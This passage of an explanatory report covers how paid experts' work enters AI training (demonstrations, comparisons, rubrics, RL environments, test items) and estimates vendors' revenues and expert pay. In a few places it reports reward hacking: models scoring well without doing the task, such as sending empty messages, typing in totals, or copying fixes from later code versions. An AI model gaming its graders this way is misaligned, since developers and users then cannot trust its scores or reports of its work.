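# What AI developers' spending on expert human data shows about their reliance on human knowledge

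## How expert work enters the training of AI models

Expert data is material that people with professional or advanced academic knowledge are paid to produce for training or testing AI models. These experts include doctors, lawyers, physicists, accountants and programmers. The buyers are developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train their own general-purpose models. They usually buy through a data vendor, a firm that recruits the experts, assigns the work and checks it. From 2024 to 2026, the trade in expert data grew from a small business to one worth billions of dollars a year. Developers now also buy training environments, simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and software scores the results.

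What an hour of a doctor's time does for a model depends a great deal on where in training it lands.

### The stages of training

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the developer gathers a large body of existing writing, has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the correct token more likely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained the model used in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Doctors wrote some of the text on such pages, but for patients and colleagues, not on commission from a developer.

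A pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it continues text instead of answering. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Given a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, produced more story assignments, because writing exercises often follow one another on the web.

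Developers fix this in the stages after pretraining, which is when they start paying experts. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token method as pretraining, but on a small set of chosen example answers, so the model learns to give similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a question, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the grader can be a test, a program or another model.

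The arithmetic is simple enough to show. DeepSeek's method samples a group of rollouts for each question, 16 in this case, and gives each one an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. Training then makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less so. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Nowhere in this procedure does anyone show the model a good answer. It only needs a question and a score.

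### One medical question, five products

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The answer is broadly no, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is the usual first choice, and she should check with whoever manages her warfarin. A developer can pay a doctor to turn this question into five quite different things.

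The most obvious form of expert work is a demonstration, a worked example for the model to imitate. The doctor writes the reply she would give, and supervised fine-tuning makes that reply more probable when the model is given this question or a similar one. The model may learn a fact it lacked, but more often it probably learns how to answer, including which point to lead with, how much to explain, and when to send the patient to a clinic. It learns only from what the doctor wrote, though, and a doctor who briefly considers the patient's kidneys and moves on doesn't write that down. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that human-written answers in general tend to leave out the reflecting and checking that led to them.

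She could also compare two answers that the model has already written. One warns against ibuprofen and says why; the other says a few days at a low dose should be fine. She picks the first. A single choice is thin material, so the developer collects thousands of them and trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, the reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

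$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a coin toss; a gap of one point means about a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The reward model then serves as the grader in reinforcement learning, and it scores answers that no person has ever read. What the main model learns from this is what raters like. That overlaps with being right, but it isn't the same thing. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their model hedged too much on simple questions, and they suspected their own instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Developers still buy this kind of work: a passage from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Opus 4.8 model, which the website ConductAtlas reproduces, lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid workers do, next to safety evaluation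 and adversarial testing.

A comparison records that the doctor preferred one answer and not why. A rubric records the why. It is a list of criteria, and for the warfarin question it might begin like this:

- advises against ibuprofen unless her own doctor approves it (essential)
- names bleeding as the reason (essential)
- suggests paracetamol (important)
- lists the signs of bleeding that need urgent care (important)
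- recommends aspirin instead (pitfall)

A grader, usually another language model, checks the answer against the list, and the weighted total becomes the reward. The main model learns to cover what the doctor would look for, in any wording. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. Rubrics also help with questions that do have one, because they can penalise an invalid step in a mathematical argument that still reaches the correct number.

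Experts need not write the rubrics, however. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training on medical and scientific questions with rubrics of 7 to 20 items each. OpenAI models wrote all of these rubrics because few expert-written ones existed and commissioning them costs money. The models worked from reference answers already in the datasets, so the training still drew on human knowledge, but indirectly and without new spending on experts.

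The fourth product is a task, which is an instruction and a grader for the result. Barber and Denain, who consulted 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguish the task from its environment, which is the set of actions open to the model and the software those actions affect. Our doctor's question could become a task inside a copy of a hospital records system. The model gets the patient's chart and an instruction to arrange pain relief. It has to open the medication list, notice the warfarin, look up recent blood tests and enter an order. The grader is a short program that checks whether the model ordered a safe dose of a drug that doesn't interact with warfarin and included a message to the warfarin clinic. Engineers build the software, while the doctor supplies a realistic patient and defines a good outcome.

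Here the model learns a way of working that the doctor never wrote out, and she may not know the best sequence of clicks herself. Barber and Denain's interviewees repeatedly raised two requirements that make her job harder than it looks. The grader has to withstand reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the work, such as sending the clinic an empty message. The task also has to be hard but possible. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, which follows from the arithmetic above. For people who write tasks, one founder ranked knowledge of the field and skill at prompting above machine-learning skill.

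The last product is a test item. It can have the same question and the same rubric or grader as a training item, but the developer keeps it out of training and uses it only to measure the model. The results help the developer judge whether the model can be trusted with a patient on warfarin, and perhaps what to buy next. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026, it told Axios, as a selling point, that physicians had led the testing of the underlying models (*ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors*, 2026). For ChatGPT Health, its product for patients, the company worked with 260 physicians from around the world, according to Becker's *Why ChatGPT Health worries — and excites — physicians*.

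These products overlap. Barber and Denain found that developers use the same task for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or as a source of demonstrations. To get demonstrations, they run the model until it succeeds, then fine-tune on the successful rollout, so the example answer comes from a model and only the standard of success comes from a person. Vendors often can't tell which use their customers have in mind. So a reader can't tell from a budget line for "medical tasks" whether the model ended up imitating a doctor.

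### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A well-documented early use of the first two products on that list was InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built by applying both to GPT-3. OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors to do the labelling, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. They produced demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked between four and nine answers for each of another 33,000. A further 31,000 prompts had no human labels, and a reward model trained on the rankings scored the answers to those. This was enough for raters to prefer the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

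These contractors were not subject-matter experts. Of the 19 who answered a survey about their background, most had an undergraduate degree, about 37% had a master's, and none had a doctorate. OpenAI generally told them to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, so a contractor who followed the rules might well have skipped the warfarin question. Any two contractors agreed on the best answer only about 73% of the time. None of this mattered much for teaching a model to answer instead of rambling. It matters more once the model writes medical answers in which a layperson can't find mistakes, because a layperson's preference then provides very little information, which is roughly why a doctor is needed.

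In January 2025 DeepSeek seemed to show a way to train models without any of them, whether laypeople or doctors. Its researchers took a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and went straight to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Fixed rules checked whether the final answer matched the reference, whether code passed its tests, and whether the reasoning was inside the proper tags. The researchers avoided a learned reward model for this training because they had seen models exploit such graders in long runs. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or more than five million attempts.

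The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human entrants. The model also began to write much longer solutions, try alternatives and go back over its own steps, though no one had given it examples of this. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that hard questions, a reliable grader and enough computing power are what matter, not large-scale human annotation.

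R1-Zero learned without human demonstrations, but it still relied on human knowledge. The researchers point out that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions, so the model could already produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers from OpenAI's models. People had written most of the questions used in reinforcement learning, which included 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming contest problems and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Under 7.3% of the science questions dealt with health and medicine. Each question came with a reference answer or a test. These questions are tasks in the sense used above, and writing them was expert work, but DeepSeek hadn't commissioned most of it. Teachers and contest organisers had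 done it years earlier for other reasons.

The method was also limited to tasks that could be graded reliably. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to check them. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same passage and did poorly on general writing. DeepSeek turned to people again for DeepSeek-R1, the product it released. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a model imitated their rewrites at scale, and people checked the output. For tasks without a reliable score, DeepSeek used human annotation to create training examples and ran reinforcement learning only briefly.

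| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference in open-ended chat) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The later stages barely improved the model's mathematics and made it somewhat worse at science, but they made it a much better conversational assistant. Not all of that improvement can be credited to the human annotators, because the same stages also included a lot of model-written data and further reinforcement learning. Still, the pattern suggests that human judgement helped most where no rule could score the answers, as is the case in much of medicine.

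### Imitation and experience

Three months later David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, turned this sort of result into a general thesis. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides AI into an era of human data, in which models learn by imitating people and pleasing raters, and an era of experience, in which they learn from the consequences of their own actions. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, human data is close to running out and doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs in a formal language and generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker.

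Silver and Sutton don't count reinforcement learning alone as experience, because they also care where the score comes from. This part of their essay bears most on paid experts. When a doctor rates a model's advice as good or bad, she does so before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement", and they think it limits the model, which can't discover a better treatment if the rater doesn't recognise it as better. They contrast it with grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the world after the model has acted. Their own health example is an assistant that learns from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity.

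By this standard, a demonstration is plain imitation. Comparisons and rubrics let the model make its own attempts but score them by prejudgement. The task in the hospital records system is harder to classify. It resembles experience because the model acts, the software responds, and the model can find routes the doctor never thought of. Yet the grader checks the order against what the doctor decided beforehand was safe. A fully grounded reward would depend on whether the patient's knee improved and whether she bled, and no developer can collect those outcomes five million times. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials and other physical tests can't be sped up.

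They also acknowledge in a footnote that "Experience and human data are not exact opposites", since people are part of the world a model learns from. For example, a patient's report that her pain has gone is a grounded signal. They also expect that a small amount of human data may steer a large amount of learning by trial and error, so their thesis is less absolute than its title. Silver nonetheless left DeepMind to found a company based on the idea, Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly around a billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

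Developers have kept paying doctors to help train models. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang take the growth of the human data market as a sign that the stages after pretraining rely heavily on human work, often by experts, and that this work will be the bottleneck if the trend continues. DeepSeek's conclusion points the other way, but less clearly than it first appears, because developers also buy hard questions and reliable grading from experts once existing exams run out. A doctor may be paid to supply knowledge that the model lacks and will copy, or to provide problems for it to practise on and grade its answers. It is therefore unclear whether heavy spending on experts shows that models still depend on human knowledge.

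## How much developers pay for expert data

Developers rarely publish what they spend on doctors, lawyers and other experts, so most of the evidence comes from the vendors they pay. That evidence is patchy because the vendors are private companies that choose which numbers to release, and because press reports often mix up different kinds of numbers.

Booked revenue is what a vendor took in over a completed period, such as a calendar year. Annualised revenue is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing vendor it is much higher than the revenue of any actual year so far. Gross revenue, whether booked or annualised, counts everything customers pay, including the part the vendor passes on to the experts. Vendors also often cite new business, the value of contracts they have signed, which may take years to become revenue.

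### Scale AI's revenue in 2024

Mixing these up can change an estimate of the market by half a billion dollars. Scale AI was for years the best-known data vendor, with OpenAI, Google and Meta among its customers. Its 2024 revenue was about $870 million, roughly 15% below its goal, according to investor documents described in The Information's *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale*. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) instead gives more than $1.4 billion for the same year.

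The lower figure is almost certainly right. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025) gives figures close to both, with revenue of $870 million for the year and an annualised rate that had reached $1.5 billion by the end of it. A Scale spokesman quoted by the venture capital firm BOND also mentioned more than $1.5 billion in new business that year. The higher figure probably comes from mistaking either the annualised rate or the new business for the year's revenue.

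Scale's later statements show that its 2024 revenue was almost certainly not $1.4 billion. The company told Forbes, for *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), that it took in just under $1 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in its entire history. If it had taken in $1.4 billion in 2024, only about $100 million would be left for 2016 to 2023. But the spokesman said that revenue grew by 160% in 2024, which puts 2023 alone at about $335 million.

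Estimates for 2023 also differ. Sacra's *Scale AI*, a profile from a firm that estimates the finances of private companies, puts annualised revenue that year at $760 million, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If Scale entered 2024 at that rate and left it at $1.5 billion, it should have taken in more than $1 billion during the year, unless business slumped partway through.

### The other vendors

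Surge AI, which Edwin Chen founded in 2020 and has run without outside investors, was probably bigger than Scale by 2024. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* gives its revenue that year as $1.2 billion, while Sacra's *Surge AI* treats the same number as an annualised estimate. Surge has published no revenue figure since. Moreau's (2026) profile of Chen, *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives the only figure for 2025, $1.4 billion, but Kourabi and Patel believed in January 2026 that the annualised rate was closer to $1 billion. So it isn't clear from outside whether Surge grew in 2025.

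Revenue figures are easier to find for the newer vendors, because they have been raising money or their figures have leaked. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting service and moved into expert data over the next two years. Its annualised revenue rose from $75 million in February 2025 to $450 million that October, according to Contrary Research. Its gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) notes that co-chief executive Brendan Foody has said annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June.

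Handshake, a twelve-year-old job site for college graduates, grew faster still. Its AI training business was a few months old and bringing in $5 million to $10 million a year when its growth sped up. About a year later, its annual revenue rate was close to $1 billion, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Turing, which used to match companies with software engineers, and micro1, another former recruiter, are both smaller.

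| Vendor | Period | Revenue | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2023 | about $335 million | estimated from stated growth | BOND |
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | booked | Forbes |
| Scale AI | 2025 | just under $1 billion | booked | Forbes |
| Surge AI | 2024 | $1.2 billion | booked or annualised; sources differ | Contrary Research |
| Surge AI | 2025 | $1.4 billion | estimated, weakly sourced | Moreau |
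| Mercor | October 2025 | $450 million | annualised | Contrary Research |
| Mercor | 2025 | about $360 million | booked, gross, worked out from growth | The Information |
| Mercor | January to June 2026 | $614 million | booked, gross, six months | The Information |
| Mercor | June 2026 | $2 billion | annualised, gross | Riley |
| Handshake | January 2026 | $550 million | annualised, gross | The Information |
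| Handshake | later in 2026 | nearly $1 billion | annualised, gross | The Information |
| Turing | undated | about $300 million | annualised | Contrary Research |
| micro1 | August 2026 | $500 million | annualised, gross | Contrary Research |

Turing's figure may be stale, since Contrary Research repeats it unchanged in profiles from different months of 2026.

Valuations are a poorer guide to spending than revenue because they include expected growth that may not happen. Forbes estimated in September 2025 that Surge was worth $24 billion, and the company discussed raising money at a $30 billion valuation, but as of August 2026 it had not announced a completed share sale that would confirm either figure. Investors valued Turing at $2.2 billion in March 2025 and micro1 at $500 million that September, when micro1's annualised revenue was still below $100 million.

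### From cheap labelling to professional work

Some of this money goes to non-experts, and in the early years most of it probably did. Scale started out with a large number of contractors who labelled text and images for earlier AI systems (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). The work needed many people but little training, and vendors sent much of it to poorer countries, where Contrary Research puts typical pay at $5 an hour.

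Cheap labels can be inaccurate. In 2022, Surge reviewed a Google dataset in which workers in India had sorted Reddit posts by emotion, and it judged 30% of the labels severely wrong. One worker had labelled a sarcastic remark about cold McDonald's as love. Surge sells expensive labelling, so it had an incentive to find mistakes. The raters lacked familiarity with American internet slang, rather than the kind of degree needed to check a medical answer like the one about warfarin.

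Scale gradually brought in better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. Mercor, Handshake and Surge made such contractors their main selling point. By October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarizes an earlier Bloomberg article, reports the highest rate, up to $1,000 an hour from Surge for people who have run startups or been partners in venture capital firms.

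| Work | Hourly rate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling in poorer countries | about $5 | undated | Contrary Research |
| Generalist work for Surge | $25–50 | August 2026 | Contrary Research |
| Engineering, law, medicine and finance for Surge | $75–150 | August 2026 | Contrary Research |
| Average across Mercor's experts | $85 | October 2025 | Contrary Research |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
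| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Attorneys | $400 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Startup chief executives and venture capital partners | up to $1,000 | November 2025 | Slashdot |

Most of these are advertised rates, and a recruiter can advertise $400 an hour without hiring anyone for many hours at that rate. Mercor's average of $85, about a fifth of that, is a better guide to what a typical expert earns. It is still 17 times the $5 an hour that the old kind of labeller earned. The difference is hard to explain unless developers thought experts could do something that cheaper labellers couldn't.

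Some developers were cutting back on cheaper, generalist work at the same time. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, hires its trainers directly and calls them tutors. In September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 of them, as Reuters reported in *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). xAI told staff by email that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The team's internal chat channel shrank from more than 1,500 members to just above 1,000 over one Friday, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). The next morning xAI announced that it would immediately increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

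It's unclear whether xAI ever kept its promise. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company had paused hiring of specialists for its chatbot by June 2026. The dismissals are therefore better evidence than the promise. xAI decided it could do without most of its lay trainers and acted on that within a day.

### Meta's stake in Scale and the customers who left

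In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new "superintelligence" unit. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion but gave Meta no voting power.

Meta's payment is by far the largest in the history of the trade, but estimates of what developers spend on expert data should exclude it because Meta was buying shares and hiring a chief executive. They should include Meta's promise to keep buying Scale's services every year through 2030. According to Simplify's *Scale AI*, Forbes estimates that this commitment is worth nearly half of Scale's sales. That would be a little under $500 million a year.

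Meta's competitors had a reason to leave Scale once Meta owned half of it, because a vendor's orders show what each developer is trying to teach its models. Google planned to cut ties, and OpenAI confirmed within days that it was phasing out its work with Scale. Contrary Research also lists Microsoft and xAI among the companies that pulled back.

OpenAI's departure is more useful evidence about expert data than the others, because the company gave a different reason for leaving. According to Metz, a spokesperson said that Scale had only ever met a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs and that OpenAI had begun winding down the work before the deal. Over the previous six to twelve months, OpenAI had concluded that Scale couldn't supply enough expertise for the reasoning models and agents it was building. It had been relying more on newer vendors such as Mercor. This account partly conflicts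 with what OpenAI's chief financial officer had suggested only a week earlier, that the company meant to keep working with Scale. But Forbes had already reported that the wind-down was months old, so the need for better experts was probably one of the reasons OpenAI left.

Scale AI's finance chief told CNBC that the company's data business had grown every month since its deal with Meta, although Scale had laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, in July 2025 (*Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky*, 2025). Scale AI's *Scale's next era* (2026) calls 2025 the company's highest-revenue year and reports that the data business is now profitable.

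Even if all of this is true, Scale may have lost a lot of business. It ended 2024 with annualised revenue of $1.5 billion and expected $2 billion for 2025, but took in just under $1 billion, about a third less than if it had kept up its December 2024 pace. Monthly growth since June 2025 means little if June was the low point. Some of the 2025 revenue also came from customers other than AI developers. Scale builds AI applications for companies and governments, and the US Department of War awarded it two contracts that year worth nearly $200 million in total.

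### Mercor's accounts

Much of the business that Scale lost went to Mercor, whose leaked finances let us trace payments most of the way from a developer to an expert.

The two headline figures look as if they contradict each other. Twice $614 million is about $1.2 billion, and Foody was talking about $2 billion. But annualised revenue comes from one month. A rate of $2 billion means that Mercor took in about $167 million in June, which leaves $447 million for the five months before it, or an average of $89 million each. A company that grew by about 25% every month would produce roughly this pattern, in millions of dollars from January to June:

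$$55 + 68 + 85 + 107 + 133 + 167 \approx 614$$

This path is a reconstruction, since only the total and the June figure are known. In July Foody said that the rate had doubled from $1 billion four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. That is consistent with the reconstructed figure for March of $85 million a month, or $1.02 billion a year.

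The half-year total was 70% higher than Mercor's revenue for the whole of 2025, so that year's revenue must have been about $360 million. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of the same documents, mistakenly describes the 70% as year-on-year growth. That would mean Mercor took in $360 million in the first half of 2025, or $60 million a month, when its monthly revenue was between $6 million and $38 million.

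Developers accounted for about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $559 million, and other customers for the remaining $55 million. Mercor has named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers, as well as newer firms such as Thinking Machines Lab. This concentration makes its revenue fragile. Meta, for example, stopped working with Mercor after attackers breached Mercor's systems in March 2026, and had not resumed by late July.

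Mercor pays experts about two thirds of what it collects. Of $614 million, roughly $410 million goes to the experts and $205 million to Mercor, which pays its own staff and other costs from its share. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying the experts and other direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If the doctor from the warfarin example earned Mercor's average of $85 an hour in both years, a developer would have paid about $116 for an hour of her time in 2025 and about $127 in 2026.

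At $85 an hour, $410 million pays for about 4.8 million hours, or 4,600 people working 40-hour weeks for six months. This is a surprisingly small workforce for the vendor with the highest reported revenue in the trade. It's also hard to reconcile with Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), which describes more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Split among five million people, $410 million would be $82 each for half a year, slightly less than an hour's pay. Most of the five million have presumably registered or sat an interview but done little or no paid work. The figure of around 30,000 in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) is far more plausible as a count of active experts, who would then have earned an average of nearly $14,000 each over the six months.

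Mercor's earlier figures are not all consistent, which is a reason to treat annualised figures as approximate. In October 2025 it said it was paying experts more than $1.5 million a day. Even if it paid only on weekdays, that is $390 million a year, which implies gross revenue of about $530 million at a gross margin of 27%. Yet its annualised revenue figure for the same month was $450 million. Perhaps that figure was a month or two out of date, which would matter a good deal because Mercor was growing so fast.

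On 10 November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, up from $10 billion in October 2025. Foody mentions that part of the money went to buying shares from employees, and Riley notes that Mercor hasn't disclosed how much. The valuation is ten times Mercor's gross annualised revenue in June, but about 30 times the part of that revenue it keeps. The new investors evidently expect growth to continue, and Mercor told them to expect annualised revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of the year.

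### An industry total

Published estimates of the whole market differ too widely to be much help. Contrary Research cites one that puts data labelling at $2.6 billion in 2026, but Mercor and Surge together almost certainly take in more than that. It also calculates its own figure of $35 billion to $70 billion by assuming that companies spend 10 to 20% as much on data as on computing, a ratio that comes from the chief executive of Turing, which sells data. Nobody has found vendors with anywhere near that much revenue.

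Adding up the vendors' revenues gives a cruder but safer estimate. The four vendors with usable figures for 2024 are Scale, Surge, Turing and Invisible Technologies. Their combined revenue was between $2.2 billion and $2.5 billion, of which Invisible made $134 million. The total for 2025 is probably between $3 billion and $4 billion, and Surge's revenue is the biggest uncertainty. A total for 2026 requires some guesswork, because the year isn't over and most of the figures are annualised.

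Mercor's total for the year would be $1.6 billion if it kept June's pace for six more months, and about $1.8 billion if it grew to its own target. The estimates for Handshake and micro1 use similar arithmetic. Those for Surge, Scale and Turing stay at roughly the last known level because no better figures were available. The estimate for Prolific, a British platform for online data work, is about $350 million, from a listing beside Asplund (2026), *Surge AI revenue, growth, and valuation*.

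| Vendor | Gross revenue in 2026, estimated ($ billion) | Part that is expert data for developers, estimated ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | 1.6–1.8 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Surge AI | 1.0–1.4 | 0.5–1.4 |
| Scale AI | 0.9–1.1 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Handshake | 0.8–1.0 | 0.7–1.0 |
| micro1 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Turing | 0.3 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Prolific and Invisible | 0.5 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Total | 5.4–6.5 | 3.4–5.8 |

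So developers are probably spending between $3.5 billion and $6 billion on expert data through vendors in 2026. If the other vendors pass on the same share as Mercor, experts receive between $2.3 billion and $4 billion of that. The range in the right-hand column is wide because nobody publishes how revenue divides between experts and everyone else, so most of the entries are judgements about how much revenue to exclude.

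An estimate of what developers pay for expert data first has to exclude work by people who aren't experts. Surge advertises for generalists as well as specialists, and experts make up only 30% of the participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS. Data companies' revenue also includes sales of training environments, which Surge now markets as its biggest product. Mercor bought an environment company, Deeptune, in July 2026. Some customers aren't developers, such as the US Army and Air Force, which buy from Surge, and Scale's clients for AI applications. Chinese developers should be included, and the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to Contrary Research. Mercor wants more of this business and plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

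On the other hand, the total leaves out experts whom developers hire themselves. xAI has done this since its launch. A thousand full-time tutors at a hypothetical $50 an hour would cost it about $100 million a year, none of which would appear in any vendor's revenue. OpenAI is also building an in-house team, and has its own software platform, Feather, for managing contractors. Kourabi and Patel expect this to get OpenAI more data for the same money, because it avoids paying the vendors' margins. If they are right, vendor revenue could level off while spending on experts continues to rise. The total could also be too low because Surge may well have grown since 2024 without disclosing it. If its revenue had doubled, that would add about a billion dollars.

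PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast that OpenAI would spend $500 million on training data this year, which allows one rough check from the buyers' side. Kourabi and Patel thought OpenAI spent more on data than Anthropic and many other developers. If none of OpenAI's main rivals spent more than $500 million, the total could hardly be much above $3.5 billion, the bottom of the range. But the forecast looks too low and may be older than the article. By June 2026, Mercor alone was collecting money from developers at an annual rate of about $1.8 billion, and Meta's pledge to Scale was nearly as large as OpenAI's entire forecast.

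## What developers pay for training environments

Developers want models that can do office work, so some of the money that data vendors collect goes on software for models to train in, rather than on experts' answers. The Information reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are teaching their models to use programs such as Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for customer support and Cerner for health records. People who buy and sell these training environments have been fairly open about the price of a single item, but developers' annual spending on them is much harder to establish.

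### Inside a copied spreadsheet

Foody (2026) writes in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* that an environment consists of software, tasks and "verifiers" (graders). One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of Excel in which the model has to make a pivot table showing revenue by region. A pivot table summarizes a longer list, so a list of 4,000 sales in five regions would become five revenue totals.

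The copy often comes as a container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. A developer can start thousands of identical copies and throw each one away after a single attempt, so it doesn't matter if the model deletes the sales data. Kourabi and Patel describe a design from HUD, a tooling company, in which a small server sits between the model and the program. The model writes a command, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. The server carries it out in the spreadsheet and sends back the result, and the model writes its next command.

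When the model stops, the grader compares the workbook with a reference solution and gives it a 1 or a 0. Graders are easy to get wrong. If the grader checks only the five regional totals, the model could add up the sales some other way, type in the totals and score 1 without making a pivot table. An engineer can add a check for a real pivot table, but the grader may have other gaps, and a founder told Barber and Denain that closing them all takes a great many rounds. In programming tasks, models have cheated by looking at later versions of the project, where someone had already fixed the bug. Plato, a startup that sells simulated workplaces, grades how the model reached its result as well as the result itself, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*.

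The developer then compares many attempts at the same task, using arithmetic like DeepSeek's. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +7.9 and each failure gets about −0.13. Training then makes every command in the successful attempt more likely, including any pointless clicks, because the score covers the whole attempt. Over many attempts and tasks, pointless clicks should appear in failures about as often as in successes, so their effects should roughly cancel out.

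When all 64 attempts get the same score, there is nothing to compare, and the developer has paid for them without the model learning anything. How often this happens depends on the model's true success rate:

| Model's success rate on the task | Chance that 64 attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 2% | 73% |
| 3% | 86% |
| 30% | almost 100% |
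| 99% | 47% |
| 100% | 0% |

At the 2 or 3% success rate that buyers ask for, most groups of 64 attempts contain at least one success and one failure. If the model never solves a task, the seller can still show that it's possible by having a second person solve it without seeing the answer.

Developers may still want a few tasks that are too hard for the model for now. One person told Barber and Denain that a good set might include some tasks the model solves 0% of the time, some it solves 5% of the time and some it solves 30% of the time, because the first group becomes learnable once the model has trained on the others. When the model solves a task about 70% of the time, the developer might drop it for a harder one. Tasks therefore become less useful as the model improves, while the software lasts longer. Kourabi and Patel describe copied websites as a one-time purchase that developers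 reuse for later models.

### What the parts cost

Barber and Denain's interviews are the best public source on prices, though a limited one. They spoke to nine people and got written answers from nine more, and some of their figures come from a single person. They took the price of a basic website copy from Kourabi and Patel rather than from their interviews.

| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
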